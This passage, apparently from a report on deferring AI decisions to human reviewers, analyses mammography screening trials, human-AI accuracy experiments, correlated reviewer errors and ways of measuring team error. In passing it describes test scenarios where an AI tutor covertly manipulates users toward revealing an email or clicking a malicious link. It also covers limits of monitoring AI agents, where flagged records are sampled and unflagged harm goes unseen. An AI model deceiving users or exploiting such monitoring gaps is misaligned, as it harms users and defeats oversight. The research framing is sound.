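These figures depend heavily on a statistical correction. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI software for each examination, and some used it for those it had tagged as normal but switched to their usual software for the rest, so the AI group had easier cases. Before the correction, the detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, an increase of only about 8%. The researchers had not expected this behaviour, and they changed their analysis plan to give the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be read with or without the AI software. The result held up in several checks, but a randomised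 trial would not have needed the correction.

In the earlier simulation, Leibig and colleagues assumed that radiologists would accept every warning. In PRAIM, radiologists dismissed just over half of the 2,233 warnings they saw. The warnings they accepted led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. More than a third of these recalls found a cancer, compared with about one in seven of all recalls in the AI group. Nobody yet knows how many of the dismissed warnings were for cancers.

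### Would it be safe to stop reading the "normal" examinations?

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if the AI had cleared every woman whose examination it tagged as normal, without a radiologist. Across both groups, this would have removed 56.7% of the reading. The detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than the control group's, and the recall rate 15% lower.

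Detection would hardly fall because radiologists found few cancers among these examinations. In the AI group, they recalled 1,905 of the women tagged as normal, and 20 of those recalled had cancer. The other 1,885 were false alarms, about 94 for each cancer found. By the cost formula given earlier, having people read these examinations is worthwhile only if a missed cancer is considered more than about 94 times as bad as a false recall, even ignoring the cost of the radiologists' time.

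That ratio may be too high, because seeing the tag may have made radiologists less careful. In the control group, where neither radiologist submitted a report with the AI software, they found 25 cancers among the 107,164 examinations that the AI, running in the background, had tagged as normal. That is 2.3 per 10,000, compared with 1.3 in the AI group, with only about 45 false recalls per cancer. The numbers are small and the groups were not randomised, so the difference could have other causes. But to measure what radiologists would add, an operator should not show them the AI's tag.

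The calculation also leaves out cancers that neither the AI nor the radiologists detected, because PRAIM has not yet reported interval cancers. In *ESR Essentials*, Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025) recommend on behalf of the European Society of Breast Imaging that radiologists treat AI as an optional aid whose findings they may always overrule.

### MASAI: a second reader for the suspicious cases

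The Swedish MASAI trial is the strongest test so far because it randomised women and then counted interval cancers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it assigned 105,934 women to either AI-supported screening or the usual reading by two people without AI.

In MASAI, a radiologist reads every examination, so coverage is zero and the trial does not use deferral in the strict sense. The AI scores each examination from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist reads examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The software also helps radiologists find suspicious areas in the images. Suspicious cases therefore get a second opinion instead of going to a single reviewer, using time saved on cases that no longer need two readers.

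AI support reduced radiologists' reading by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. If the 44% refers to the number of readings, the average examination had 1.12 readings instead of 2, so about one woman in eight had a second reader.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. The detection rates in the table's first row come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper that summarises an earlier publication from the trial.

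| | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial mainly tested whether AI support would increase interval cancers. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%. They observed a 12% decrease, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The whole interval was below the 20% limit, but the trial didn't establish that AI support reduces interval cancers. The AI-supported group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89) and fewer above the smallest size category (38 compared with 48), though the researchers present these counts only as descriptions.

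These figures come closer to team error than any others in this section because they include the mistakes of everyone involved. With a specificity of 98.5%, each group had about 15 false alarms per 1,000 women. Adding the interval cancers gives about 16.5 errors per 1,000 with AI and 16.7 without. If every mistake counts equally, total error barely changed, and the clear gain was the time saved for radiologists.

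The rise in sensitivity looks more impressive but must be interpreted with care. Adding the first two rows of the table gives about 8.0 known cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.8 without, though randomisation should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers. Chance may explain part of the difference, but most of it is probably cancers that AI-supported screening found and that went undetected in the other group for the full two years.

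Those hidden cancers don't count as misses in the control group, because nobody knows about them yet. If the control group had as many cancers as the AI group, its true sensitivity was about 63%, and AI support helped more than the table shows. But some of the extra cancers might never have harmed the women, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. According to the position paper, this is less likely, because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The next screening round should help settle the question, because hidden cancers that keep growing should then turn up in the control group.

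MASAI can't show which part of the arrangement produced the benefit. The extra cancers may have been found because of the second readings, the marks on the images, or radiologists paying more attention when they saw a high score. The trial also doesn't show what would happen if the AI cleared women with no reader, as in Leibig and colleagues' simulation. That simulation estimates how much work this might save, assuming radiologists behave as they did in the past. Nobody has published a trial of this size in which the AI makes the final decision on the easy cases and researchers then count the cancers it missed.

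### Why deferral may work better here than elsewhere

Mammography suits deferral partly because so many cases are easy. The AI rates more than half of all examinations as clearly normal, and radiologists find almost no cancers among them. An operator can save a great deal of work by leaving these examinations to the AI, even if reviewers are not much better than the model on the rest.

The reviewers are also specialists, unlike the newcomers in the camera-trap experiment. The German radiologists found their deferred cases harder than average too, but still raised far fewer false alarms on them than the AI would have.

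Radiologists and AI also seem to miss partly different cancers. The 204 cancers found after PRAIM's warnings are direct evidence, since a radiologist had first judged each of those examinations normal. Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, compared several ways of reading the same 55,000 women's mammograms. One radiologist and an AI together found 261 cancers, while two radiologists found 250 (Pesapane, Nicosia and colleagues, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening*). The AI would have been a poor replacement for the second radiologist if it had missed the same cancers as the first.

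But the overlap is still large among cancers that screening misses. In Norwegian data, the AI version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87% of the cancers found at screening but only 45% of interval cancers. MASAI's rule would have sent more than half of those interval cancers to a single reader.

A second reader often could not have helped either. For *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the original mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. They found no sign of cancer in 69% of the cases, even though they knew it had developed. Better reading might have caught the cancer in the other 31%.

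Screening programmes eventually find out whether many of their decisions were right, which content moderators rarely do. A biopsy shows whether a suspicious lesion is cancer, and cancers diagnosed between screenings or at later ones reveal many of the misses. Researchers can use these results to set thresholds and to check the combined accuracy of the AI and the human readers, including on the cases that the AI cleared.

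Counting the interval cancers from a single screening round takes about two years, and the software changes in the meantime. Vara updated its AI models three times during PRAIM's 20 months. An operator who judges an update by the cancers found at screening could be misled. In the Norwegian data, a newer version of the AI used in MASAI gave its top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1%, but the share of interval cancers given that score stayed at about 45%.

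## What helps when reviewers are no better than the model on deferred cases?

In the German mammography data, radiologists raised far fewer false alarms on the deferred cases than the AI would have. In other settings, reviewers are no better than the model on the cases they receive, so deferral takes up their time without removing errors. The operator can try to improve the reviewers' answers, ask them for something other than an answer, add a second reviewer, or leave the case undecided.

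### A test with 1,886 questions

Xu and colleagues found that people did worse than an AI model on the questions where the model's confidence was lowest, and they also tried two ways of helping those people. They took 1,886 questions from nine existing collections, covering expert knowledge, factual search, long texts, and conversations in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. More than 420 paid participants answered them, at least three per question. Participants could search the internet and use AI tools, but could not rely on AI alone. The model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, answered each question 20 times. The researchers used its most common answer and the average confidence it reported for that answer.

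They dropped one collection because the model got 98.3% of it right. They used 40% of the remaining questions to convert the model's reported confidence into more realistic probabilities and to set thresholds, then measured accuracy on the other 952:

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One person | 43.5% |
| Three people, by vote | 49.9% |
| Model | 68.9% |
| Best rule for choosing between the vote and the model | 69.3% |

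The 0.4-point improvement amounts to about four questions. Xu and colleagues estimate that their study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small, so it can't establish that choosing between people and the model helped.

On 8.9% of questions, the people were right and the model was wrong. Choosing perfectly between their answers would therefore have raised accuracy to about 78%, but the best rule achieved about a twentieth of that gain. The model's confidence was a poor guide to which questions people could correct. On the deception questions, it separated the model's right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance.

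Xu and colleagues noticed some patterns in the questions on which people and the model disagreed. In the factual searches, all 12 questions that only people got right needed a single lookup, while the model did better when it had to link several facts. In conversations where an AI tutor had a hidden aim, people noticed social manipulation, such as steering the user towards revealing a researcher's email address, while the model detected technical threats such as suspicious links. A system could use these patterns to choose cases for review by type instead of by confidence, but the researchers did not test such a rule on new questions.

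The participants had experience checking AI output but were not experts in the subjects. Chemists might do much better on the chemistry questions. The study also used only one model, and its training data may have included some of the questions, since most came from public collections.

### Showing two answers or splitting the question

Both forms of help were for the questions on which the model was least confident, and the researchers measured the results on 122 of these. In one condition, participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation.

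In the other, the model split each question into smaller ones, about nine on average. It answered them all and asked a participant for help with the roughly one-fifth on which its confidence was below 80%. The model then combined the parts into a final answer.

The next table gives the accuracy of individual answers. The model itself was right on 37.7% of the questions:

| | Model right (46 questions) | Model wrong (76 questions) | All |
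|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 43.5% | 19.3% | 28.4% |
| Two answers shown | 60.9% | 24.6% | 38.3% |
| Question split into parts | 35.8% | 20.5% | 26.3% |

Showing two answers raised accuracy by almost ten points, but about two-thirds of that gain came from questions the model had already got right. The operator would have had the right answers to those without deferring them. On the questions the model got wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

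By the formula given earlier, deferring to unaided participants lowers error only if the model is wrong on more than about 75% of the questions it defers. Showing participants two answers lowers that threshold to about 61%. The model was wrong on 62% of the deferred questions, so the help turned a harmful deferral into one that made almost no difference.

Participants often followed the suggestions too readily. When the model's main answer was wrong, they chose one of its suggestions 61% of the time. Those choices were correct 22% of the time, compared with 28.9% when participants rejected the suggestions.

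The results also varied by task. The following table counts correct answers by the vote of three people, calculated from the paper's percentages:

| Task | Questions | No help | Two answers | Split | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual search | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 | 6 |
| Long stories | 16 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Varied reasoning tasks | 46 | 13 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
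| Very hard expert questions | 11 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Deception | 17 | 9 | 13 | 0 | 14 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 47 | 36 | 46 |

With so few questions in each row, most of these differences could be due to chance. Still, Xu and colleagues' explanation for the two-answer results is plausible. A suggestion helps when it makes the right answer easier to check, for example by directing a reader to one passage in a long story. It does harm when checking is tedious and people accept the suggestion instead.

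The paper's introduction says that both methods improved accuracy on these questions, but its results show that splitting lowered it, mainly because splitting produced no correct answers on the deception questions. In one conversation, an AI tutor giving gardening advice was trying to get a user to click a malicious link. The model split the task into ten questions about weeds, ground cover and cats, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. A better instruction to the model might fix this, though the researchers haven't tested one.

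Without the deception questions, splitting gave 36 right answers out of 105, compared with 34 for unaided people and 32 for the model alone. The gain on long stories had little to do with human judgement, because the model answered almost every part itself and scored the same as it did alone. Factual search is better evidence for splitting, because people answered almost half of the parts, often by looking up a fact the model was unsure about.

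### Giving reviewers more to check with

Combining people and AI has worked better in fact-checking. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied this task in *Human-AI Complementarity*, and Xu and colleagues report accuracies of 80.6% for people, 87.7% for the AI and 89.3% for the combination. The combination's error rate was therefore 10.7%, compared with 12.3% for the AI alone. People were only about seven points behind the AI, compared with 19 in the later study, so they may have been able to correct it in more cases. Jain and colleagues also found that simply showing people the model's output often didn't help, and that the form of assistance mattered.

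Other forms of assistance come from research on *scalable oversight*, which looks for ways people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Shi and colleagues list several proposals, including AI critics and debates between models. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested two simple versions in *Confirmation bias*.

In one experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They knew that the model was usually but not always right, and it was right on three of each person's four questions. Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. They would have scored 75% by accepting its answer every time.

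Half of the participants read arguments for both possible answers before the conversation. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the improvement during the experiment did not differ significantly between the groups. In an unplanned analysis, those who read both arguments were more accurate on the questions that the model got wrong. If this result replicates, the method could be more useful for deferred cases than for a random sample, because the model is wrong more often on deferred cases.

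Some participants found the model's mistakes by getting it to contradict itself. Recchia and colleagues warn that this is unlikely to work with a model that is skilfully deceptive or consistently wrong.

People had more time in the second experiment. Each of 106 freelancers answered 48 questions, doing about 20 minutes of online research on each one after reading GPT-4's answer. Half also received a list of points to check, written by the same model. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it, while the model scored 75%, so about 16 hours of work per person produced no improvement over accepting every answer. Research made people more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong.

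The experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and a newer model might write better arguments or lists. But it would probably also make fewer mistakes that people could correct. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had done better than either alone. They concluded that the people probably helped partly because they knew facts that the model didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models learn more.

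Good advice can also mislead a reviewer if she counts the same evidence twice. Suppose half of the patients with certain symptoms have a disease, and a positive test is three times as common among those who have it as among those who don't. A doctor reviewing such a case should put the chance of disease at 75% after a positive test. An AI system that uses the same test result also reports 75%. If she treats its report as separate evidence, she triples the odds a second time and arrives at 90%. She would then wrongly give a treatment that is justified only above 80%.

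Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) analyse this mistake mathematically in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. In their analysis, advice helps if the person and the AI draw on mostly different information. If the overlap is moderate, a weak AI system makes decisions worse and only a strong one improves them. If the overlap is large, decisions are better when one of the two decides alone. They have not tested these results on real reviewers, but when a model and a reviewer look at the same photograph, their information probably overlaps a lot. This is another reason to withhold the model's answer and, where possible, give the reviewer evidence she doesn't already have.

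### Asking for a fact instead of a verdict

Sometimes a reviewer has useful information but can't reach a better verdict with it alone. Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, give a simple example in which deferral can't help but asking for that information solves the problem completely. In a medical version, the diagnosis depends on a test result and on the patient's history:

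| | No earlier illness | Earlier illness |
|---|---|---|
| Low test result | Diagnosis A | Diagnosis B |
| High test result | Diagnosis C | Diagnosis D |

All four combinations are equally common. The model has only the test result, which narrows the diagnosis to two possibilities, so it is right half the time. The doctor has only the history and is also right half the time. Accuracy stays at 50% no matter how many cases the system defers.

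If the doctor instead tells the model the patient's history, the model can give the right diagnosis every time. Even if she reports the history wrongly in 10% of cases, the error rate falls from 50% to 10%. Choosing perfectly between their two separate diagnoses would do worse, because if each guesses at random between two remaining possibilities, both are wrong in 25% of cases.

Pugnana and colleagues call their method "learning to ask". It uses one model that works without the reviewer's information and another that includes it. Where mistakes all count equally, the benefit of asking is:

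- value of asking = (model's error rate without the information) − (error rate of the model that includes it)

When the number of questions is limited, they should go to the cases where this value is highest, as with reviews. The formula doesn't include the reviewer's own accuracy as a decision-maker. Ordinary deferral is the special case in which the information is the reviewer's answer and the second model repeats it.

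The researchers report that their method outperformed learning to defer on both synthetic and real tasks when experts gave more than an answer. They also point out that a common risk score for bleeding in the stomach and gut uses nine measurements but leaves out the use of blood thinners, which doctors consider.

Developers need past cases in which someone recorded the additional information to train the second model. Many archives contain the doctor's decision but not the facts behind it. The reviewer must also have information the model lacks. A person who sees only the same camera-trap photograph as the model has no extra facts to report.

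In this arrangement the final answer comes from a model, so it is not deferral in the sense used here. A hospital that wants a doctor to be accountable may find that unacceptable. In the example, though, the hospital could just as well show the doctor the test result, and she could make the diagnosis herself without needing to see the model's conclusion.

### Adding a second reviewer

If reviewers make mistakes independently, a second one can catch most of what the first misses. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, uses this reasoning to argue for AI as a second check on laboratory safety. If a person misses 20% of hazards and an AI system independently misses 40%, together they miss 8% (0.2 × 0.4). These figures are illustrative and assume that the person acts on every correct warning. Radpour acknowledges that errors are most dangerous when they are related.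 If the AI system missed every hazard that the person missed, together they would still miss 20%.

How much independence helps also depends on the rule for combining answers. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, consider two judgements that are each wrong 20% of the time:

| | Independent mistakes | Identical mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 4% | 20% |
| At least one wrong | 36% | 20% |

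Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of harmful cases and wrongly flag 20% of harmless ones. If their errors are independent and one flag is enough for action, together they miss only 4% of the harmful cases but wrongly flag 36% of the harmless ones. Adding a reviewer can therefore reduce missed harms but increase total error when harmless cases outnumber harmful ones.

Beaumaster and Schrater also measured how often real people get the same case wrong. They used labels for 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, judgements of emotion in 7,442 video clips, and forecasts on 497 questions about future events. On the photographs, three people were all wrong 39 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. The ratio was 2.7 on each of the other two tasks.

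Individual mistakes on the photographs were rare, so even the figure of 39 corresponds to few shared failures. With an individual error rate of about 5%, three people all fail on roughly 50 photographs in 10,000, rather than the one or so expected if their errors were independent. The problem remained even among highly accurate forecasters. Three from the most accurate tenth were all wrong on 2.95% of questions, compared with 0.15% under independence. By the paper's formula, those three were equivalent to only about 1.6 independent forecasters.

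Reviewers who don't influence each other can still be wrong on the same cases if some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose each reviewer is wrong on 5% of 900 easy cases and 60% of 100 hard ones, for an overall error rate of 10.5%. Three reviewers would then all be wrong on about 22 of the 1,000 cases, almost all of them hard (100 × 0.6³ = 21.6). Cubing the overall error rate would give an estimate of only about one case.

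Deferral concentrates these hard cases, so voting can increase errors. If the 100 hard cases have two possible answers, one reviewer makes 60 mistakes on average. A majority of three makes about 65, because two wrong votes are more likely than two right ones. With more possible answers, the wrong votes may split among several options, so voting can still help. In Xu and colleagues' data, combining three reviews per question by vote raised accuracy on the low-confidence questions from 28.4% to 35.2%, still below the model's 37.7%.

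Disagreements between two reviewers can also show an operator where to use scarce expert time. If two reviewers decide the same 100 hard cases independently, they will disagree on about 48, both be wrong on 36 and both be right on 16. A specialist who is 90% accurate could decide the 48 disagreements, leaving about 41 errors across the 100 cases. If she had time for all 100, sending them directly to her would leave only 10 errors.

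A second reviewer is most useful if she has different knowledge and doesn't see the first reviewer's answer. The forecasters could see their teammates' forecasts. After adjusting for question difficulty, two teammates were wrong together 1.15 times as often as two people from different teams. People with the same training shared no extra mistakes. The organisers may not have assigned teams at random, so seeing each other's forecasts may not be the only cause of the teammates' shared mistakes.

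Using more copies of the same AI model as reviewers adds very little. Beaumaster and Schrater asked models to work out how players in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, were using hints. A single copy of Claude Opus 5.5 misjudged 11% of the players for whom it had evidence, and three copies all misjudged the same 9%. In teams of different Claude models, all members misjudged the same 7.5%, even though they were less accurate on average.

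Second readings are also expensive if every case gets one, which is why the MASAI trial reserved them for the most suspicious mammograms.

### Leaving the case alone

When neither the model nor the reviewer is reliable enough, the better choice may be to take no action. Beaumaster and Schrater calculate how accurate a decision-maker has to be for acting to be worthwhile. Let a correct action gain one unit compared with doing nothing, and let a wrong action lose L units. Acting is better on average only if:

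- chance of being right > L / (1 + L)

| Loss from a wrong action, compared with the gain from a right one | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|
| Half as large | 33% |
| Equal | 50% |
| Twice as large | 67% |
| Four times as large | 80% |
| Nine times as large | 90% |

If a right action gains 1 unit and a wrong one loses 2, and the model and the reviewer are each right on 60% of a group of deferred cases, then acting on either one's answers loses an average of 0.2 units per case (0.6 − 0.4 × 2), while taking no action loses nothing.

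Beaumaster and Schrater describe an example from Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate and can deceive each other. Players correctly judged 91.4% of the time whether a message was a lie. If they had believed every message, they would have been right 94.9% of the time, because lies were rare. Acting on their suspicions was worthwhile only if believing a lie was more than six times as harmful as making a false accusation.

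In computer simulations of the card game Hanabi, guesses about teammates had to be more accurate to be worth acting on when a wrong action did more harm. A team loses a life for each wrongly played card. Acting on guesses became worthwhile at 62% accuracy when the team had five lives, and at about 85% when it had one.

Doing nothing is a good option when it does little harm and someone can act later. A person who can't tell whether an AI agent should delete a file can refuse permission, which may cause only a short delay. But an untreated patient may get worse, and a bank that leaves an application undecided has in effect rejected it. The formula accounts for this by measuring gains and losses relative to the result of doing nothing. If waiting does harm, a right action gains more by comparison and a wrong one loses less, so acting is justified at a lower accuracy. The operator's total losses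 must include those from undecided cases, just as they must include those from refused ones.

### When a safety guarantee depends on the reviewer

Some theoretical work on safe AI assumes that an agent can hand decisions to a trusted person, called a mentor. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, study an idealised agent that considers many possible explanations of how its environment works and judges each plan by its worst result under any sufficiently plausible explanation. When the agent hands over a decision, it can learn from what the mentor does.

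Under the paper's assumptions, the agent's performance approaches or exceeds the mentor's in the long run, while the chance that it defers falls towards zero. A sufficiently cautious agent is also very likely to avoid kinds of events that have never happened before.

The performance guarantee is relative to the mentor, so it allows the agent to make as many mistakes as the mentor would. In the earlier 10,000-case example, the reviewer working alone made 800 mistakes, so a system that also made 800 would meet such a guarantee. If the mentor regularly misses one kind of tumour, the agent can miss it just as often. The guarantee against new kinds of event doesn't cover that mistake either, because the mentor has already made it.

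The agent may still do better than its mentor if it can detect her mistakes from its rewards. But if the mentor also supplies the rewards or the "correct" answers, the agent may be unable to detect those mistakes. Someone who relies on such a guarantee therefore needs to know the mentor's error rate on the cases the agent hands over. For participants in the camera-trap experiment, that rate was about 40%.

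## How can the error of the whole team be estimated?

To calculate team error, an operator needs the deferral rate, the model's error rate on kept cases and the reviewer's error rate on deferred cases. The deferral rate is in the system's log, but the error rates are harder to get because someone has to establish the correct answers for a sample of cases.

The operator should measure the reviewers' error rate on cases that the system actually deferred and that reviewers decided in their normal work, with the usual pace and queue. Even the message on the screen can affect this rate, as the experiments with camera traps and respiratory failure showed. The operator should also store the model's own answer on each deferred case, without showing it to the reviewer, to compare the two later.

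### The reviewer's verdict can't be the answer key

In many organisations, the only label for a deferred case is the reviewer's verdict. If the operator treats that verdict as correct, reviewers will never appear to make mistakes. In the hospital example, suppose each scan has two possible readings, and the doctor and the model are both wrong on 8% of the deferred scans:

| | True figure | Doctor's verdict treated as correct |
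|---|---|---|
| Doctors' error rate on deferred scans | 15% | 0% |
| Model's error rate on deferred scans | 20% | 19% |
| Value of review | 5 points | 19 points |
| Team error | 7.3% | 2.8% |

The 19% is the share of scans on which the doctor and the model disagree. It includes 7% where the doctor was wrong and the model was right. Counting her mistakes against the model makes review look almost four times as valuable as it is.

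A consensus of several people is a better answer key than one person's judgment, but checking against it can still miss errors. Suppose three doctors each misread 15% of scans independently, and the majority reading counts as correct. The majority is wrong on about 6% of scans. Each doctor disagrees with the majority on 12.8% of scans, which is less than her true error rate of 15%, partly because her own vote helps to decide the majority.

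The result is worse if the doctors find the same scans hard. If each doctor misreads 15 of every 100 scans, and all three misread 10 of those in the same way, each appears to be wrong on only about 5% of scans when measured against the consensus. The AI system tends to defer scans that all the doctors find hard, so the consensus is least reliable on the scans for which the operator most needs it.

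Agreement between experts gives some idea of how often reviewers err. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), three experts judged the results of 280 runs of AI-assisted social science research, without knowing which version of the system had produced them. Their average kappa was 0.67, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If about half the results were faulty, two experts with that kappa would disagree on about 16.5% of them. At least one expert is wrong in each disagreement, so their average error rate would be at least 8%.

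The best answer key uses information that the reviewer didn't have, such as a biopsy or a later diagnosis. If there is no such information, a panel of specialists can take more time to decide the case, without seeing the reviewer's verdict or counting her vote. Some cases will still have no agreed answer, and the operator should report them separately.

### Kept cases need checking too

Operators often learn the outcome of a case only after certain decisions. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody can observe whether that person would have returned for trial. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) describes the same problem in child welfare, where some outcomes are visible only for the families that officials chose to investigate. Medicine has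 a related problem called verification bias, which occurs when only some patients get the test that settles the diagnosis.

A deferring system can create the same problem. A doctor who reads a deferred scan may order a biopsy, which shows whether she and the model were right. If the model clears a scan by itself, the patient has no biopsy, and a missed cancer may stay hidden for years. The operator then has good data on the deferred scans and almost none on those the model decided.

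*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic monitors its own AI agents. Each week, automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of the agents' work, or one or two in every thousand, and people read about 50 of the flagged records. Reading flagged records can't show how many harmful actions are in the unflagged ones.

Statistical corrections often don't solve the problem. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard adjustments for biased samples often fail even when the data include everything that influenced the selection. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact estimates under two assumptions:

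- Among cases that look the same in the data, those with known outcomes are no different from the others. This fails if a judge noticed something that nobody recorded.
- Every kind of case has some chance of getting a known outcome. This fails under a fixed confidence threshold, because the most confident cases never go to a reviewer.

Checking a random sample of kept cases makes both assumptions true by design. Texas does something similar by randomly sending about 10% of test answers to human scorers. Occasional random checks would also help a system that learns from its own reviews, like the one from KTH, because otherwise it gets no new evidence about the cases it has stopped deferring.

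The people who check kept cases also make mistakes, which distort the estimate more when the model's errors are rare. Suppose the model is wrong on 20 of 1,000 kept cases with two possible answers, and a checker is independently wrong on 3%. They will disagree on about 49 cases, so the model's error rate will appear to be 4.9% instead of 2%. A specialist who settles those 49 disagreements can correct most of this overestimate. She should also review some cases on which the model and the checker agree, because both may be wrong.

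### What would have happened without deferral?

Palomba and colleagues treat deferral the way researchers treat a medical treatment whose effect they want to measure. Each case has two potential outcomes, which are whether the reviewer would answer correctly and whether the model would. The effect of deferral on a case is +1 if only the reviewer would be right, −1 if only the model would be right, and 0 otherwise. The value of review is the average effect over all deferred cases.

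When a model defers a case to a human reviewer, the operator can often observe both potential outcomes, because the model can still answer the case without anyone acting on its answer. This is impossible in a drug trial, where nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. If the correct answers are also available, the operator can directly calculate the effect of deferral on each case.

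This calculation compares the team with a model that decides everything. A hospital where doctors used to read every scan may instead want to know whether the new system makes fewer errors than the doctors did. The hospital can't tell from the deferred scans alone, because doctors haven't read the scans that the model kept. It could get those readings by including a random sample of the kept scans in doctors' ordinary work.

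The model's answers on deferred cases may also be missing, for example because a company refuses to give them to an outside auditor or because running the model on every case costs too much. Palomba and colleagues then use a *regression discontinuity design*, which compares cases just above and just below the threshold.

Suppose a hospital sends scans to doctors when the model's confidence is below 0.80. Doctors correctly read 85% of 400 scans just below the threshold, and the model correctly reads 78% of 400 scans just above it. If the two groups are otherwise alike, review at the threshold raises accuracy by about 7 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 5 points. Accuracy may change with confidence even within these groups, so the researchers fit a line to the results on each side and compare the two lines at the threshold.

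The result applies only near the threshold, so it doesn't show how much review helps on the least confident cases.

The method also assumes that the accuracy of both the doctors and the model would change smoothly across the threshold. If every scan from an old machine had a confidence just below 0.80, the comparison would mix the effect of the doctors with the effect of the old machine. Palomba and colleagues use placebo tests and density checks. A placebo test looks for a jump where there should be none, for example at a confidence of 0.90, where the model decides the cases on both sides. A density check looks for an unusual number of cases on one side of the threshold, which might mean that someone had adjusted scores to avoid a review. These checks can reveal a problem but can't prove the assumption holds.

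Both forms of the method also assume that deferring one case doesn't affect the result on another. This is wrong if extra cases tire the reviewer or lengthen the queue. To measure those effects, an operator could randomly assign different thresholds to different days or clinics and compare the total errors.

### How many cases to check

For a random sample of independent cases, the usual formula for the number to check is:

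- cases needed = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / (margin of error)²

Here p is the expected error rate, and 1.96 gives 95% confidence. If reviewers are wrong on about 25% of deferred cases and the operator wants to know the rate to within 5 points, the operator needs about 290 deferred cases with known correct answers (1.96² × 0.25 × 0.75 / 0.05²). Halving the margin to 2.5 points takes four times as many, about 1,150.

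Finding out whether review helps can take more cases. In the hospital example, the value of review is 5 points, and the doctor and the model disagree on 19% of deferred scans. A sample of 290 would give a range of about 0 to 10 points, which barely rules out the possibility that review has no effect.

The operator also has to divide the checks between kept and deferred cases. Suppose the hospital can check 1,680 scans:

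| Kept scans checked | Deferred scans checked | Margin of error for team error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,480 | 200 | 1.6 points |
| 940 | 740 | 1.2 points |

The second division is close to the best one. Deferred scans are 30% of the total but get 44% of the checks because the doctors' results on them vary more than the model's results on kept scans.

The formula gives too small a number if the cases are not independent. One careless doctor may make many of the mistakes, so 290 readings by a single doctor reveal little about her colleagues. If 10 doctors read 29 scans each and the correlation between any two results from the same doctor is 0.05, the 290 readings give only about as much information as 120 independent ones. Having the same 10 doctors read more scans would help less than having additional doctors read them.

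If an operator checks 300 randomly chosen cases that the AI kept and finds no errors, the true error rate among kept cases could still be as high as about 1%.

### How much review does a reliability target require?

Some organisations set a reliability target (the share of final answers that must be right) and want to know how much human review they need to meet it. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) present a method for working this out. They tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave an answer and a confidence level, and low-confidence answers were to go to a clinician.

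For a target of 76%, the researchers used half the questions to find the threshold that needed the least review while reaching 81%. They then tested that threshold on the other half, and it passed only if the 95% lower confidence bound was at least 76%. They added the five points because a threshold usually looks better on the cases used to choose it. Across all the targets and systems they tried, 95% of thresholds passed with this margin and only 46% without it.

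Two of the systems were almost equally accurate alone, GPT-5.4 at 72.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 at 72.5%. To reach the 76% target, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of cases, while Sonnet 5 needed them to review only 29.6%. Sonnet 5's confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones, so it could send fewer cases to people.

But no clinician reviewed the deferred cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right on 90% of them, whichever system deferred them and whatever the threshold. They also repeated the analysis with other assumptions:

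| Assumed reviewer accuracy | Review needed with GPT-5.4 | Review needed with Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68.8% | 41.6% |
| 85% | 49.9% | 29.6% |
| 90% | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| 95% | 29.3% | 25.6% |
| 100% | 27.2% | 25.6% |

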